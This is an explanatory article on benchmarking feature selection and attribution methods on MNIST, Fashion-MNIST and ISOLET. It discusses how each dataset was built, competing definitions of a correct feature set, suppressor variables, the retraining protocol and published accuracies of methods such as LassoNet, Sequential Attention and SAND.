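# Benchmarking feature selection and attribution methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET with known ground truth

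## The three datasets and the methods tested on them

Feature selection means choosing, from all the inputs a machine-learning model could use, a few that suffice for its predictions. Feature attribution starts from a trained model and scores every input for its part in the model's output. In both cases, a feature is a single input number, such as the brightness of one pixel or the result of one blood test. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of selection methods by Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, gives the example of clinicians who must choose among diagnostic tests with little time and money. The researchers counted 296 distinct methods in 33 surveys, benchmarks and related papers.

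Researchers who work on neural-network methods often compare them on the same three public datasets. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST of clothing images in the same format, and ISOLET of measurements from recordings of people saying the names of letters. The task is to classify each example by digit, type of garment or letter.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Classes | Official split (training / test) | One feature is |
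|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 images | 784 | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000, different writers | the brightness of a pixel |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 images | 784 | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000, different products | the brightness of a pixel |
| ISOLET | 7,797 recordings | 617 | 26 | 6,238 / 1,559, different speakers | a computed acoustic measurement |

### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed how the makers of MNIST built it in the 1990s from handwriting collected by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's training set came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test set from 500 high school students, whose digits were substantially harder to recognise. To make the training and test images similar, the makers of MNIST put digits from half of the students in each set and filled the rest with employees' digits. No writer appears in both sets, according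 to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MNIST*. The makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it by its centre of mass in a frame of 28 by 28. Each image therefore has 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 255.

Because of how the images are ordered, a researcher who takes the first few thousand gets a narrower sample of handwriting than one who draws at random. Yadav and Bottou found that students wrote the first 5,001 test images and 48 employees wrote the other 4,999, whose clean digits add little to the total error. Students' and employees' digits alternate through nearly all of the training file, and the employees' digits are grouped by writer.

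The frame leaves part of every MNIST image empty. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images, so only 719 ever change. Many of those change rarely. A common filter for near-constant columns, run on a sample of MNIST, keeps only about 250 pixels.

A random choice of 50 MNIST pixels will contain about four that never change and, by the looser filter, about 34 that hardly change. A selection method can therefore beat random choice largely by avoiding the mostly empty border, and a simple check of each pixel's variance would do that too.

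Fashion-MNIST is a later, harder substitute for MNIST that needs no change to existing code. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, used front-view photographs of 70,000 different products from the online shop Zalando and sorted them into ten classes, including trousers, coats, sandals and bags. They trimmed the background from each photograph, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels and padded the shorter side. Each class has 7,000 images, of which a random 6,000 are in the training set. MNIST is only roughly balanced, with 6,313 fives and 7,877 ones.

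A garment in Fashion-MNIST usually reaches from edge to edge in one direction, while an MNIST digit has a margin on all sides. This probably explains why MNIST has significantly more "dead" pixels, which change in few or none of the training images. Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023) call this difference fundamental in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*. Their method can force the chosen pixels to spread across either four or nine blocks of the image. With about 100 pixels to choose, going from four blocks to nine lowered accuracy on MNIST in all four settings they tried and raised it on Fashion-MNIST in three of four. They suggest the inactive edge of the MNIST images as one reason. A rule for placing pixels that suits one of these datasets may not suit the other, even though both have the same file format.

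### ISOLET

The speech in ISOLET was recorded in 1990. According to the Center for Spoken Language Understanding's *ISOLET Corpus Release 1.3* (2002), 75 men and 75 women, all native English speakers, sat in a quiet laboratory and said each letter of the alphabet twice when a screen prompted them. That would make 7,800 recordings, but the public dataset has 7,797. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *ISOLET* page, the usual place to download the dataset, attributes the three missing ones to probable recording difficulties.

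ISOLET's official split separates the training and test sets by speaker. The documentation file by Cole and Fanty (1994), *ISOLET (Isolated Letter Speech Recognition)*, describes five groups of 30 speakers, named isolet1 to isolet5. The first four groups form the training set of 6,238 recordings, and isolet5 forms the test set of 1,559. A model must therefore recognise letters spoken by people who were not in its training data. Many papers instead use random splits, which remove this requirement and affect accuracy, as covered in the discussion of retraining.

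The 617 columns are not raw sound. Cole and Fanty, in *Spoken Letter Recognition*, computed them for a recogniser they were building, and they designed many of the measurements by hand. Their program first located the sonorant, the voiced, vowel-like stretch at the core of a letter's name (the "ee" in B). It then took measurements before, during and after that stretch:

- Spectral coefficients, which give the strength of the sound at different frequencies, make up 352 of the columns. The program averaged the spectrum over seven equal slices of the sonorant, for example, and sampled it again in the consonant before it.
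- Contour features trace how four simple quantities rise and fall through the recording. One is the number of times the waveform crosses zero, two are measures of its amplitude, and the last is how fast the spectrum changes. Each contour takes 33 columns: 11 time segments before the sonorant, 11 within it and 11 after it.
- The remaining columns include estimates of pitch, of duration and of voicing before the consonant.

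Measurements like these overlap heavily. Two neighbouring slices of the same vowel have nearly the same spectrum, and the two amplitude contours describe one waveform with and without its higher frequencies. The columns are therefore almost certain to be strongly correlated, and two methods may choose different columns that carry much the same information. Neighbouring pixels are correlated too, but a reader can see on a plot that two methods have picked adjacent pixels, or that a method has picked pixels in the corner of the frame.

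ISOLET's columns cannot be interpreted visually. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists them only as Attribute1 to Attribute617, without units. In the accompanying file, Cole and Fanty name the groups of measurements but note that the "exact order of appearance of the features is not known". If a method selects Attribute412, readers cannot tell from the documentation whether it is a frequency band in the vowel or a count of zero crossings after it.

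### Selecting features and scoring them

Feature selection usually means choosing k of a dataset's d features. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as finding the k features that give the best predictions when a model is trained on them alone. On MNIST, d is 784, and there are more than 10^79 ways to choose 50 pixels, so no practical method tries them all.

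Global selection chooses one subset of features for the whole dataset. In *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, Abid, Balin and Zou (2019) chose the same 20 pixels for every MNIST image and reconstructed the full images from them well enough that the digits were generally recognisable. Instance-wise selection chooses a separate subset for each example. For an image of an 8, it might keep the pixels on the left that close the two loops, since they distinguish it from a 3. For a 7, it might keep the bar at the top.

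Attribution methods return scores instead of a subset. For the same 8, an attribution method produces 784 numbers, usually drawn as a heat map over the image, with high values perhaps along the left-hand strokes and values near zero in the corners. Yasuda and colleagues treat instance-wise selection and attribution as more or less one problem, and converting between them is easy. Keeping the k highest scores gives an instance-wise subset, and combining the scores over many images gives a global ranking. The outputs still differ in kind, because a subset is meant to show which features can be discarded, while a score is meant to describe one trained model.

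Selection methods fall into three families. Filter methods rank features by a statistic of the data, such as variance, without using a model. Wrapper methods train models on candidate subsets and compare the results. The best-known wrapper, greedy forward selection, adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the model most. Selecting 50 MNIST pixels this way, without shortcuts, takes nearly 38,000 training runs. Embedded methods avoid these repeated runs by selecting features while training a single model.

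The concrete autoencoder of Abid and colleagues is an embedded method. It has k selector units, and each unit outputs a weighted average of all d features. The weight of feature j is

m_j = exp((log α_j + g_j) / T) / Σ_i exp((log α_i + g_i) / T)

where α_j is a learned preference for feature j, g_j is random noise and T is a setting known as the temperature. At a high temperature a unit mixes many pixels, which lets it try out combinations. Training lowers T step by step from 10 to 0.01, and the weight gathers on a single pixel. Afterwards each unit simply passes on the feature with the largest α. A second network, the decoder, has to rebuild all d features from the k values, and its error drives the learning of α. Class labels play no part, so the chosen pixels are those that best predict the other pixels. Nothing guarantees that the same pixels are the best ones for telling a 3 from an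 8.

Yasuda and colleagues' Sequential Attention uses the labels. It learns a weight for every feature not yet chosen, adds the feature with the largest weight to the subset, and repeats this until it has k features. Because the chosen features stay in the model at full weight, a pixel that duplicates one of them adds little. Older attention-based methods that score all features in one round can fill the subset with such duplicates.

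### From one paper's test set to a standard suite

Abid and colleagues also set a pattern for testing in the concrete autoencoder paper, which compared seven methods on six public datasets. Besides MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET, they used COIL-20 (1,440 small images of 20 objects, photographed from all sides), Mice Protein (1,080 samples with the levels of 77 proteins) and Activity (5,744 examples with 561 quantities from a smartphone's motion sensors). They chose MNIST and Fashion-MNIST because both are well known in machine learning. They justified treating pixels as features by arguing that the objects are centred, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image. ISOLET was already a common benchmark for feature selection.

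They used 10,000 images from each of the large image datasets, and only 6,000 of those for training and validation, because one of the competing methods ran too slowly on more. Also for convenience, they split ISOLET at random, which leaves recordings of the same speaker on both sides of the split. Papers on later neural methods, including LassoNet (2021), reported results on the same six datasets. A score labelled "MNIST" or "ISOLET" in this literature may therefore be based on a different sample or split from the official one.

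Recent studies still use these datasets. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) tested a new selection layer on Fashion-MNIST, ISOLET and the smartphone data, among others. They kept the official test set for Fashion-MNIST and split ISOLET randomly 80/20. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares variable selection methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In its MNIST results, LassoNet kept an average of 413 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 171, so the size of the "right" subset is far from settled. The paper uses pictures to judge which pixels a method picked, for instance those that separate fives from sixes.

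Schäfer and colleagues examined 368 candidate datasets for SelectArena and kept 71, all of them real-world tables. They excluded image data because they regard it as unrepresentative of the problems practitioners bring to feature selection. This is a reasonable objection, since leaving out a diagnostic test saves the cost of running it, while leaving out a pixel saves nothing on measurement. Image datasets do have the advantage that a reader can inspect the result. Switching to tables also leaves a deeper difficulty, which Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge. Without synthetic ground truth, it is hard to assess whether a method has recovered the relevant features.

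MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET all give the class of every example, but none of them lists the correct features. MNIST comes closest, because 65 of its pixels never change and so cannot help to tell one digit from another. Its data files don't show whether a method is right to select any of the other 719. ISOLET once had something like an expert's list. Cole and Fanty fed 390 of the 617 measurements to a special network for letters that sound like E, and 310 to another for M and N, based on what they expected to be useful. The published column numbers don't show which measurements they chose, so the data files can't be used to check whether a method is right to select any ISOLET column.

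## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

None of the three datasets comes with a list of correct features, so anyone building a benchmark on them must first define correctness. An "important" pixel can be one that carries information about the digit (data relevance), one that a particular trained network depends on (model reliance), or one that a person would point to when asked why the image shows a 7 (human evidence). Ground truth is the set of features that are correct under the chosen definition, known independently of the method under test.

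These definitions can disagree even on a dataset with three features. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1. The label equals x1, while x2 is random noise and x3 is an exact copy of x1. A model trained on this data happens to output x3 and ignore the other two features, and it is right every time.

| Definition | Correct set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data relevance | {x1} or {x3} | Either one alone determines the label |
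| Model reliance | {x3} | The output changes only when x3 changes |
| Human evidence | Probably {x1} | A person who knows where the label comes from would point there |

The definition of a correct answer can reverse a method's score. A model trained on x3 alone would make no mistakes. But if the answer key contains only x1, a method that selects only x3 gets a true positive rate (the share of correct features it selected) of 0% and a false discovery rate (the share of its selections that are wrong) of 100%.

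### Relevance to the data

Data relevance can be defined as membership of the smallest subset S for which

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

The left-hand side is the probability of each label y given only the features in S, and the right-hand side is the same probability given all the features. If the two are equal, the discarded features add no information about y beyond what S provides. *Panning for Gold* (2016), a paper on selecting variables with a controlled error rate, sets up the selection problem this way.

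A set with this property is a Markov blanket of the label. The full set of features is always a Markov blanket, so the useful set is a Markov boundary, which is a blanket from which no feature can be dropped. Many papers use "Markov blanket" for both. In the three-feature example, {x1, x3} is a blanket, while {x1} and {x3} are boundaries. According to the review *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019), Koller and Sahami brought the idea into feature selection in 1996.

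What counts as a correct answer depends on the target, y. The concrete autoencoder ignores the labels, so its natural target is the whole image. A benchmark that scores it on digit classification measures something it was not trained to do. That may still be a fair test, but whoever publishes the benchmark should disclose the mismatch.

The correct answer also depends on whether the equation has to hold for the whole dataset or for one example. Suppose the label equals feature b whenever feature a is 1, and feature c whenever a is 0. Global selection needs all three features. For a single example with a = 1, a and b are enough. But if b and c both happen to be 1, the label is 1 whatever a is, so {b, c} is enough too. A single example can therefore have two equally small answers even without any copied features. Instance-wise selection is further complicated by encoding, where the pattern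 of kept positions itself reveals the label. The section on subsets chosen separately for each example covers this problem.

### Why there are usually many right answers

*Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017) gives one condition under which Markov boundaries are unique. The distribution must be "faithful" to a Bayesian network, which roughly means that a graph of direct dependencies accounts for every independence in the data. Exact copies of a feature break this condition, and so do weaker forms of redundancy.

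In *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) studied the problem in genetics, where different analyses of the same data kept producing different but equally predictive sets of genes. They constructed an example with two Markov boundaries, {A, C} and {B, C}. A and B carry the same information about the label, although neither determines the other. This can happen when the part of each feature's value that is relevant to the label is the same in both features and the rest differs.

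More data does not remove the ambiguity. Statnikov and Aliferis also simulated gene measurements that closely resembled real ones and searched them for equally predictive subsets. The number of subsets fell at first as the sample grew, because some had only looked equivalent by chance. But from 4,500 samples up to the maximum of 30,000, it stayed between 53 and 279, even after they discarded any subset that contained a smaller one.

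One response is to grade features by relevance. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) distinguishes strongly relevant features, which belong to every Markov boundary, from weakly relevant ones, which may belong to some, and irrelevant ones, which belong to none. In the three-feature example, x2 is irrelevant, x1 and x3 are weakly relevant, and no feature is strongly relevant. A benchmark can then safely penalise a method for selecting x2, but it can't require x1 in particular.

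*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) avoids the uniqueness problem by judging each feature separately. It defines a feature as null if it is independent of the label once all the other features are known. By that definition, x1 is null because x3 already gives the label, and x3 is null because x1 does too. The set of correct features is therefore empty, even though either feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

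Near-copies are common in MNIST as well as among ISOLET's overlapping measurements. A pen stroke is usually more than one pixel wide, so neighbouring pixels tend to be dark together. Estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe how the examples vary, suggest how much redundancy there is. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) estimates it at 16 to 22 for ISOLET, which has 617 columns, and at 8 to 11 for MNIST images of the digit 1. The MNIST figure is disputed. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) estimates 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and argues that older methods give estimates that are too low. Even 152 is less than a fifth of MNIST's 784 pixels. These estimates don't show which pixels can replace which, but they make heavy redundancy very likely.

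The number of near-equivalent subsets grows quickly with subset size. If each of 50 well-spaced MNIST pixels has just one neighbour that would do equally well, there are 2^50 subsets of the same quality, or about 10^15.

Neighbouring pixels in real images are not exact copies, so the second pixel usually adds a little information, perhaps about the edge of a stroke. Applied strictly, the equation might then require nearly all of the 719 MNIST pixels that ever change, which could be a unique answer but would be useless for selection. In practice, a benchmark fixes the subset size k in advance or tolerates a small loss of information, and either choice again leaves many subsets nearly tied. It is therefore safer to score a subset by how well it predicts, or to accept any member of a group of interchangeable features, than to compare the subset with a single list.

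### Reliance of a trained model

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the others held fixed, can change the model's output. For a single example, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure the importance of a group of features S_j as

g_j = f(x) − f(x \ S_j)

where f(x) is the model's output and x \ S_j is the same input with that group altered or removed. They note that removal is awkward on real data, since something has to replace the missing values and the result may look like nothing the model saw in training.

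Redundancy can occur inside a model too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a model that computes a logical OR of two inputs, both switched on. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so in a test that removes one feature at a time, the first feature removed would seem useless. Benchmark designers must therefore decide whether the correct answer is the features whose removal changes the output or those that are enough to preserve it.

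*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure for finding features that are sufficient for a model's decision. Starting from a full MNIST image, it repeatedly replaces one pixel with that pixel's average value across the data, each time choosing the pixel whose replacement least reduces the model's confidence. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the model again gives the digit a probability of at least 0.7. The restored pixels form a "sufficient input subset". The procedure then masks this subset and searches the remaining pixels for another, so one image can yield several non-overlapping subsets, each sufficient for the same decision.

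They ran this on two networks of similar accuracy, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (a simpler type whose design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours). For images that at least one of them confidently classified as 4, the convolutional network depended mainly on short, connected pieces of stroke, while the perceptron used pixels spread across the whole digit. A subset of pixels sufficient for one network was usually insufficient for the other, so no single list of the pixels that matter in a given 4 could have been correct for both.

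### Evidence that people recognise

Human judgement is the easiest of the three to collect for images, and people often mistake it for model reliance. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them will learn to rely on the cross. An attribution map that highlights the cross is correct about the model, but a radiologist would probably mark it wrong.

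Carter and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on beer reviews. Annotators had marked the sentences that described a beer's aroma, and a network had learned to predict the aroma rating from the whole review. When the researchers gave the network only the marked sentences, its predicted rating often fell substantially, because it was basing many of its decisions on other parts of the review.

In MNIST, a 3 differs from an 8 partly in the blank area on the left, where an 8 has ink. A data-based definition can count those blank pixels as relevant, but a human annotation may leave them out, because someone asked to mark the evidence for a 3 would probably trace the pen strokes. ISOLET almost entirely rules out human annotation, because its features are unnamed columns of acoustic measurements and nobody can tell by looking which ones are relevant.

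The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that humans cannot provide ground-truth explanations, because if they could, methods that explain models would be unnecessary. That is right about explanations of a model, but human annotations can still show whether people find an explanation plausible. Zhou and colleagues likewise hold that agreement with human judgement supports an explanation's plausibility but does not establish that the explanation is faithful to the model.

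### Features that only cancel noise

So far, a feature that has nothing to do with the label has counted as noise. Some such features nevertheless belong in the best possible model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal case, following earlier work by Haufe. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let n be random noise independent of y, and let the two features be

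a = y + n  and  b = n

Feature b contains only noise, so it can't predict the label by itself. Feature a is informative, but it contains the same noise. Subtracting b from a removes that noise and predicts the label perfectly (a − b = y). Feature b is a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no association with the label, but a model can use it to remove noise from another feature.

The weight on a suppressor can be large. In a more general version, the noise in the two features has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, and the best linear model gives b a weight of −c·s1/s2 for every unit of weight on a. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this weight is about −1.01, so the suppressor gets a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the only feature that carries information about the label.

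*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. A reading of 130 is about what the formula gives for a healthy person who ate 110 grams (129) and for a diabetic who ate 20 grams (133). Carbohydrate intake is unrelated to diabetes in this example, but a good model needs it to interpret the reading. An attribution method may then treat carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, which a careless reader could mistake for medical advice.

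ISOLET probably contains suppressors. Every speaker said each letter twice, so traits that belong only to the speaker, such as their usual pitch, are unrelated to the label by design, but they still affect the spectral measurements. A model could therefore use any column that reflects these traits to adjust for them before predicting the letter. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) suggests lighting and weather as possible suppressors in images.

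Whether a suppressor such as b counts as relevant depends on how data relevance is defined. Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. By that standard, any credit to b is an error. But the smallest set that satisfies p(y | x_S) = p(y | x) is {a, b}, because knowing b changes what a implies about the label. A benchmark for feature selection should count b as correct, since a model without it predicts less well, while a benchmark for claims such as "this gene is associated with the disease" should count it as an error.

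Checking each feature's association with the label separately would exclude suppressors, but it would also miss features that matter only in combination. If two independent features are each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the label is their product, neither is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe illustrate this point with the product of two 0/1 variables, but their example fails because each variable is associated with the product. They conclude that distinguishing useful combinations from suppressors requires causal knowledge, which MNIST and ISOLET do not provide.

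Even "the model uses b" is ambiguous here. Editing b in the data file without changing a changes the output of a − b, but if the noise itself changes in the world, a and b change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use this case to question the idea of a model basing its decision on a feature. A benchmark can handle the ambiguity by stating which kind of change it makes.

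### Truth about the data or about the model

Many benchmarks generate labels from known features and then score attribution methods against those features. In *XAI-Units*, a test suite for attribution methods, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) object that these features describe the data, while an attribution method describes a trained model. The features may be the right answer for the most accurate possible model, but training usually produces an imperfect one, which may not use the same features. A low score may therefore reflect a flaw in the model rather than in the attribution method. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their models' weights by hand, so that they know exactly how each input affects the output.

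High accuracy does not remove the objection when features are redundant. Domeniconi and colleagues trained models to about 99% accuracy on synthetic images whose backgrounds carried no information about the label, and reasonably assumed that the models used the foreground shapes. The high accuracy supports that assumption, but it doesn't show which parts of a shape the models used. The model in the three-feature example scores 100% without using x1, the feature that generated the label.

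*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) proposes taking the ground truth from models that people can read. For a linear model, some benchmarks use the weights w_j as the correct scores. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) objects that this gives every example the same correct answer. One alternative is to use w_j·x_j, which varies with the input. However, attribution methods exist mainly to explain models too complex to read, and a method that works on a linear model may fail on a deep network.

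The argument of Lee and colleagues is convincing for attribution, but it does not apply to every selection method. Someone who uses feature selection to find out which genes affect a drug response, or which 50 sensors to install, wants to learn about the data. A selection method used this way should be judged by the data, because the model is only a tool and the method has failed if the model relies on the wrong features.

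Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the better choice depends on the purpose. They compared two versions of Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. The interventional version fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values that fit the known ones. In the three-feature example, if half of all labels are 1, a case where x1 and x3 are both 1 has 0.5 of credit to share. The interventional version gives all of it to x3. The observational version gives 0.25 each to x3 and x1, even though the model never uses x1. According to Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), these two ways of handling missing features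 agree only when the features are independent.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks:

- For a model that predicted loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time, as if the applicant were trying to qualify. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, because it listed only features the model used.
- For gene discovery, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and generated a drug response from 40 of them, plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The model had kept only some genes from each correlated group, and this version passed credit on to the others.

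The same two methods therefore ranked in opposite orders, and both rankings were correct for their purpose. A benchmark that ranks attribution methods without a stated purpose will favour one of these versions by accident.

### What can stand in for ground truth

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET, a benchmark has to rely on ground-truth proxies, which are measurable substitutes for a list of correct features. Each proxy suits only some of the definitions. For instance, retraining a model on the selected features gives x1 and x3 the same score in the three-feature example. That is correct for data relevance, but equal scores can't show which of the two features the original model used.

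| Proxy | Definition it serves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a new model trained only on the selected features | Data relevance | A fixed k, a new model for each subset, and test data that played no part in the selection |
| Change in a trained model's output when features are hidden | Model reliance | The trained model and a rule for replacing hidden values |
| Rejection of added noise features | Data relevance, for irrelevant features only | Extra columns generated independently of the label |
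| Recovery of planted features | Data relevance, and model reliance if no model can be accurate without them | Altered inputs, and usually altered labels |
| Recovery of the features in a known formula | Data relevance | Generated labels, and a rule for accepting interchangeable features |
| Match with the weights or terms of a readable model | Model reliance | A handcrafted model, or one simple enough to read |
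| Overlap with human annotations | Human evidence | Annotators, clear instructions and features that people can interpret |

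## Testing one subset for the whole dataset by retraining

Comparisons of global selection methods usually rest on a single proxy, the accuracy of a new model trained only on the selected features. The new model has no access to the discarded columns, so if it classifies well, the k selected features must carry enough information for the task. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, used a version of this test that is typical of the literature:

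1. Split the data at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. Run each selection method on the training part until it has chosen k features. Every method gets the same k, which was 50 in their main comparison.
3. Delete all other columns and train a new classifier from scratch. They used a network with one hidden layer, tried four layer sizes between k/3 and 4k/3, and kept the size with the best validation accuracy.
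4. Measure accuracy on the test part, which has played no role until now.
5. Repeat with other values of k and plot accuracy against k.

The plot is useful because methods differ most when k is small. As k approaches the full number of features, every method selects nearly the same subset, and accuracy usually levels off well before that. *Feature Selection Using Batch-Wise Attenuation and Feature Mask Normalization* (Liao, Latty and Yang, 2020) reports that 100 MNIST pixels chosen by its method gave about the same accuracy as all 784.

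Some newer methods set k automatically. *AutoNFS* (Wydmański and Śmieja, 2025) adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the share of features kept. With the default setting, each additional MNIST pixel adds 1/784, or about 0.0013, to the penalty, so it is worth keeping only if it lowers the classification loss by more than that. Comparing such a method with one that uses a fixed k requires both accuracy and subset size, or the whole curve of accuracy against k, because the subsets differ in size.

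### How the main methods select

LassoNet extends the Lasso, a standard method for linear models that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so drives many of them to exactly zero. It adds a "skip" connection, which links each input directly to the output, to an ordinary neural network. Feature j then has one skip weight θ_j and a set of weights W_jh, one for each unit h in the first hidden layer. Training solves

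minimise L(θ, W) + λ Σ_j |θ_j|  subject to  |W_jh| ≤ M·|θ_j| for every j and h

where L is the prediction error, λ sets the strength of the penalty and M is a constant, 10 by default. With M = 10, a skip weight of 0.02 allows hidden weights of up to 0.2. A skip weight of zero forces all of that feature's hidden weights to zero, which removes the feature from the network entirely. Setting M to zero would leave only the plain Lasso.

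Training starts with every feature in the network and raises λ in small steps, so features drop out gradually and one run produces subsets of many sizes. Because the penalty also shrinks the weights of the remaining features, Lemhadri and colleagues discarded the trained network and fitted a new one before measuring accuracy.

The Concrete Autoencoder instead needs a separate run for each k. Its selector units can also pick the same feature. Liao and colleagues noticed that it returned fewer than 50 distinct MNIST pixels when asked for 50. A benchmark should therefore count distinct features, because duplicates leave this method with a smaller subset than the methods it is compared with.

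Sequential Attention adds one feature at a time, which in principle requires training a model for each addition. Yasuda and colleagues instead train a single model, divide its training time into k phases and add a feature at the end of each phase. They also proved that, for linear regression, a slightly modified version is equivalent to Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, a classical algorithm that repeatedly adds the feature most correlated with the current model's errors. The proof does not cover neural networks, and their adaptation of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit to networks did poorly, with an accuracy of 0.727 on ISOLET.

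Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, select by adding noise to the inputs during training. The network receives, in place of each feature x_j,

a_j·x_j + (1 − a_j)·z_j,  with Σ_j a_j² = k

where z_j is random noise and a_j is a learned "gain". A feature with a gain of 1 passes through unchanged, while one with a gain of 0 becomes pure noise. If all 784 MNIST pixels had equal gains and k were 60, each gain would be about 0.28 and every pixel would reach the network mostly as noise. The network does better by giving useful pixels higher gains. Because the sum of squares is fixed, this lowers the gains of the others, which become noisier and less useful still. By the end of training, about k gains are close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The method keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero.

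SAND then uses the network it has just trained, without retraining. Pad and colleagues retrained the networks for the competing methods, which on MNIST received 50 more passes through the data after 100 for selection. SAND therefore needs less computation, but its score reflects both the chosen features and the weights learned during selection. Comparing the subsets alone would require training a fresh network on SAND's features too.

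### Published accuracies

Yasuda and colleagues averaged their 2022 results over five runs with k = 50, while Pad and colleagues averaged their later results over ten runs with k = 60.

| Dataset | Concrete Autoencoder, 50 features (2022) | Sequential Attention, 50 features (2022) | All features (2022) | SAND, 60 features (2025) | All features (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.909 | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.978 |
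| Fashion-MNIST | 0.839 | 0.854 | 0.869 | 0.836 | 0.878 |
| ISOLET | 0.893 | 0.920 | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.958 |

In the 2022 comparison, Sequential Attention scored higher than the Concrete Autoencoder by 4.7 percentage points on MNIST, 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.7 on ISOLET. Part of this lead is expected because the standard Concrete Autoencoder ignores the labels. Sequential LASSO, which applies the Lasso penalty repeatedly and adds one feature each time, also did better than the Concrete Autoencoder. It scored 0.959 on MNIST and tied with Sequential Attention on the other two.

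In the same study, a model using 50 MNIST pixels reached an accuracy of 0.956, compared with 0.953 for one using all 784. Discarding pixels can't add information about the digit, so the all-feature model must have performed below what its inputs allowed. It was probably too small or badly trained for 784 inputs. The network had 67 hidden units, about 4/3 of 50, which suits the selected subset. Pad and colleagues made the hidden layer a third as wide as the full input, or about 261 units for MNIST, and reached 0.978. Sequential Attention's 50-pixel accuracy is 2.2 points below that. All-feature accuracy is a useful reference only if researchers have made a serious effort to train the all-feature model well.

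A small loss in accuracy can also be a large relative increase in errors. With SAND's 60 pixels, accuracy on MNIST falls by 1.6 points, which raises the error rate from 2.2% to 3.8%. On ISOLET, the error rate rises from 4.2% to 7.4%.

By 2025 the leading methods were nearly level on these datasets. When Pad and colleagues reran Sequential Attention with 60 features, it scored 0.961 on MNIST, 0.836 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.927 on ISOLET, all within 0.1 percentage points of SAND. Their paper also reports two scores for SAND on Fashion-MNIST under the same settings, 0.836 in the main comparison and 0.832 in the tests of its settings. That difference is half the gap between the best and worst of the five methods they compared on that dataset (0.836 and 0.828). The case for using SAND on these datasets is therefore its simplicity and speed.

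### Choices that change the numbers

Lemhadri and colleagues used 10,000 MNIST images, 7,000 of them for training. Their network reached an accuracy of 0.928 with all features, and LassoNet reached 0.873 with 50 pixels. Sequential Attention's 0.956 is more than eight points higher than LassoNet's result, but its dataset had 60,000 images. The all-feature accuracies in the two studies differ by 2.5 points, so the amount of data and the training set-up probably explain some of the gap.

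They probably don't explain all of it. In *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested LassoNet on the 70,000-image dataset with 100 pixels, and it still reached only 86.8%. Their own method, which ranks pixels by how strongly a network's outputs respond to them, reached 96.2%. The difference was smaller on ISOLET, where LassoNet reached 92.3% and their method 95.5%.

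Cao and Zhang (2024), in *Study Features via Exploring Distribution Structure*, sampled the image datasets and split them 20–80 between training and testing to avoid running out of memory.

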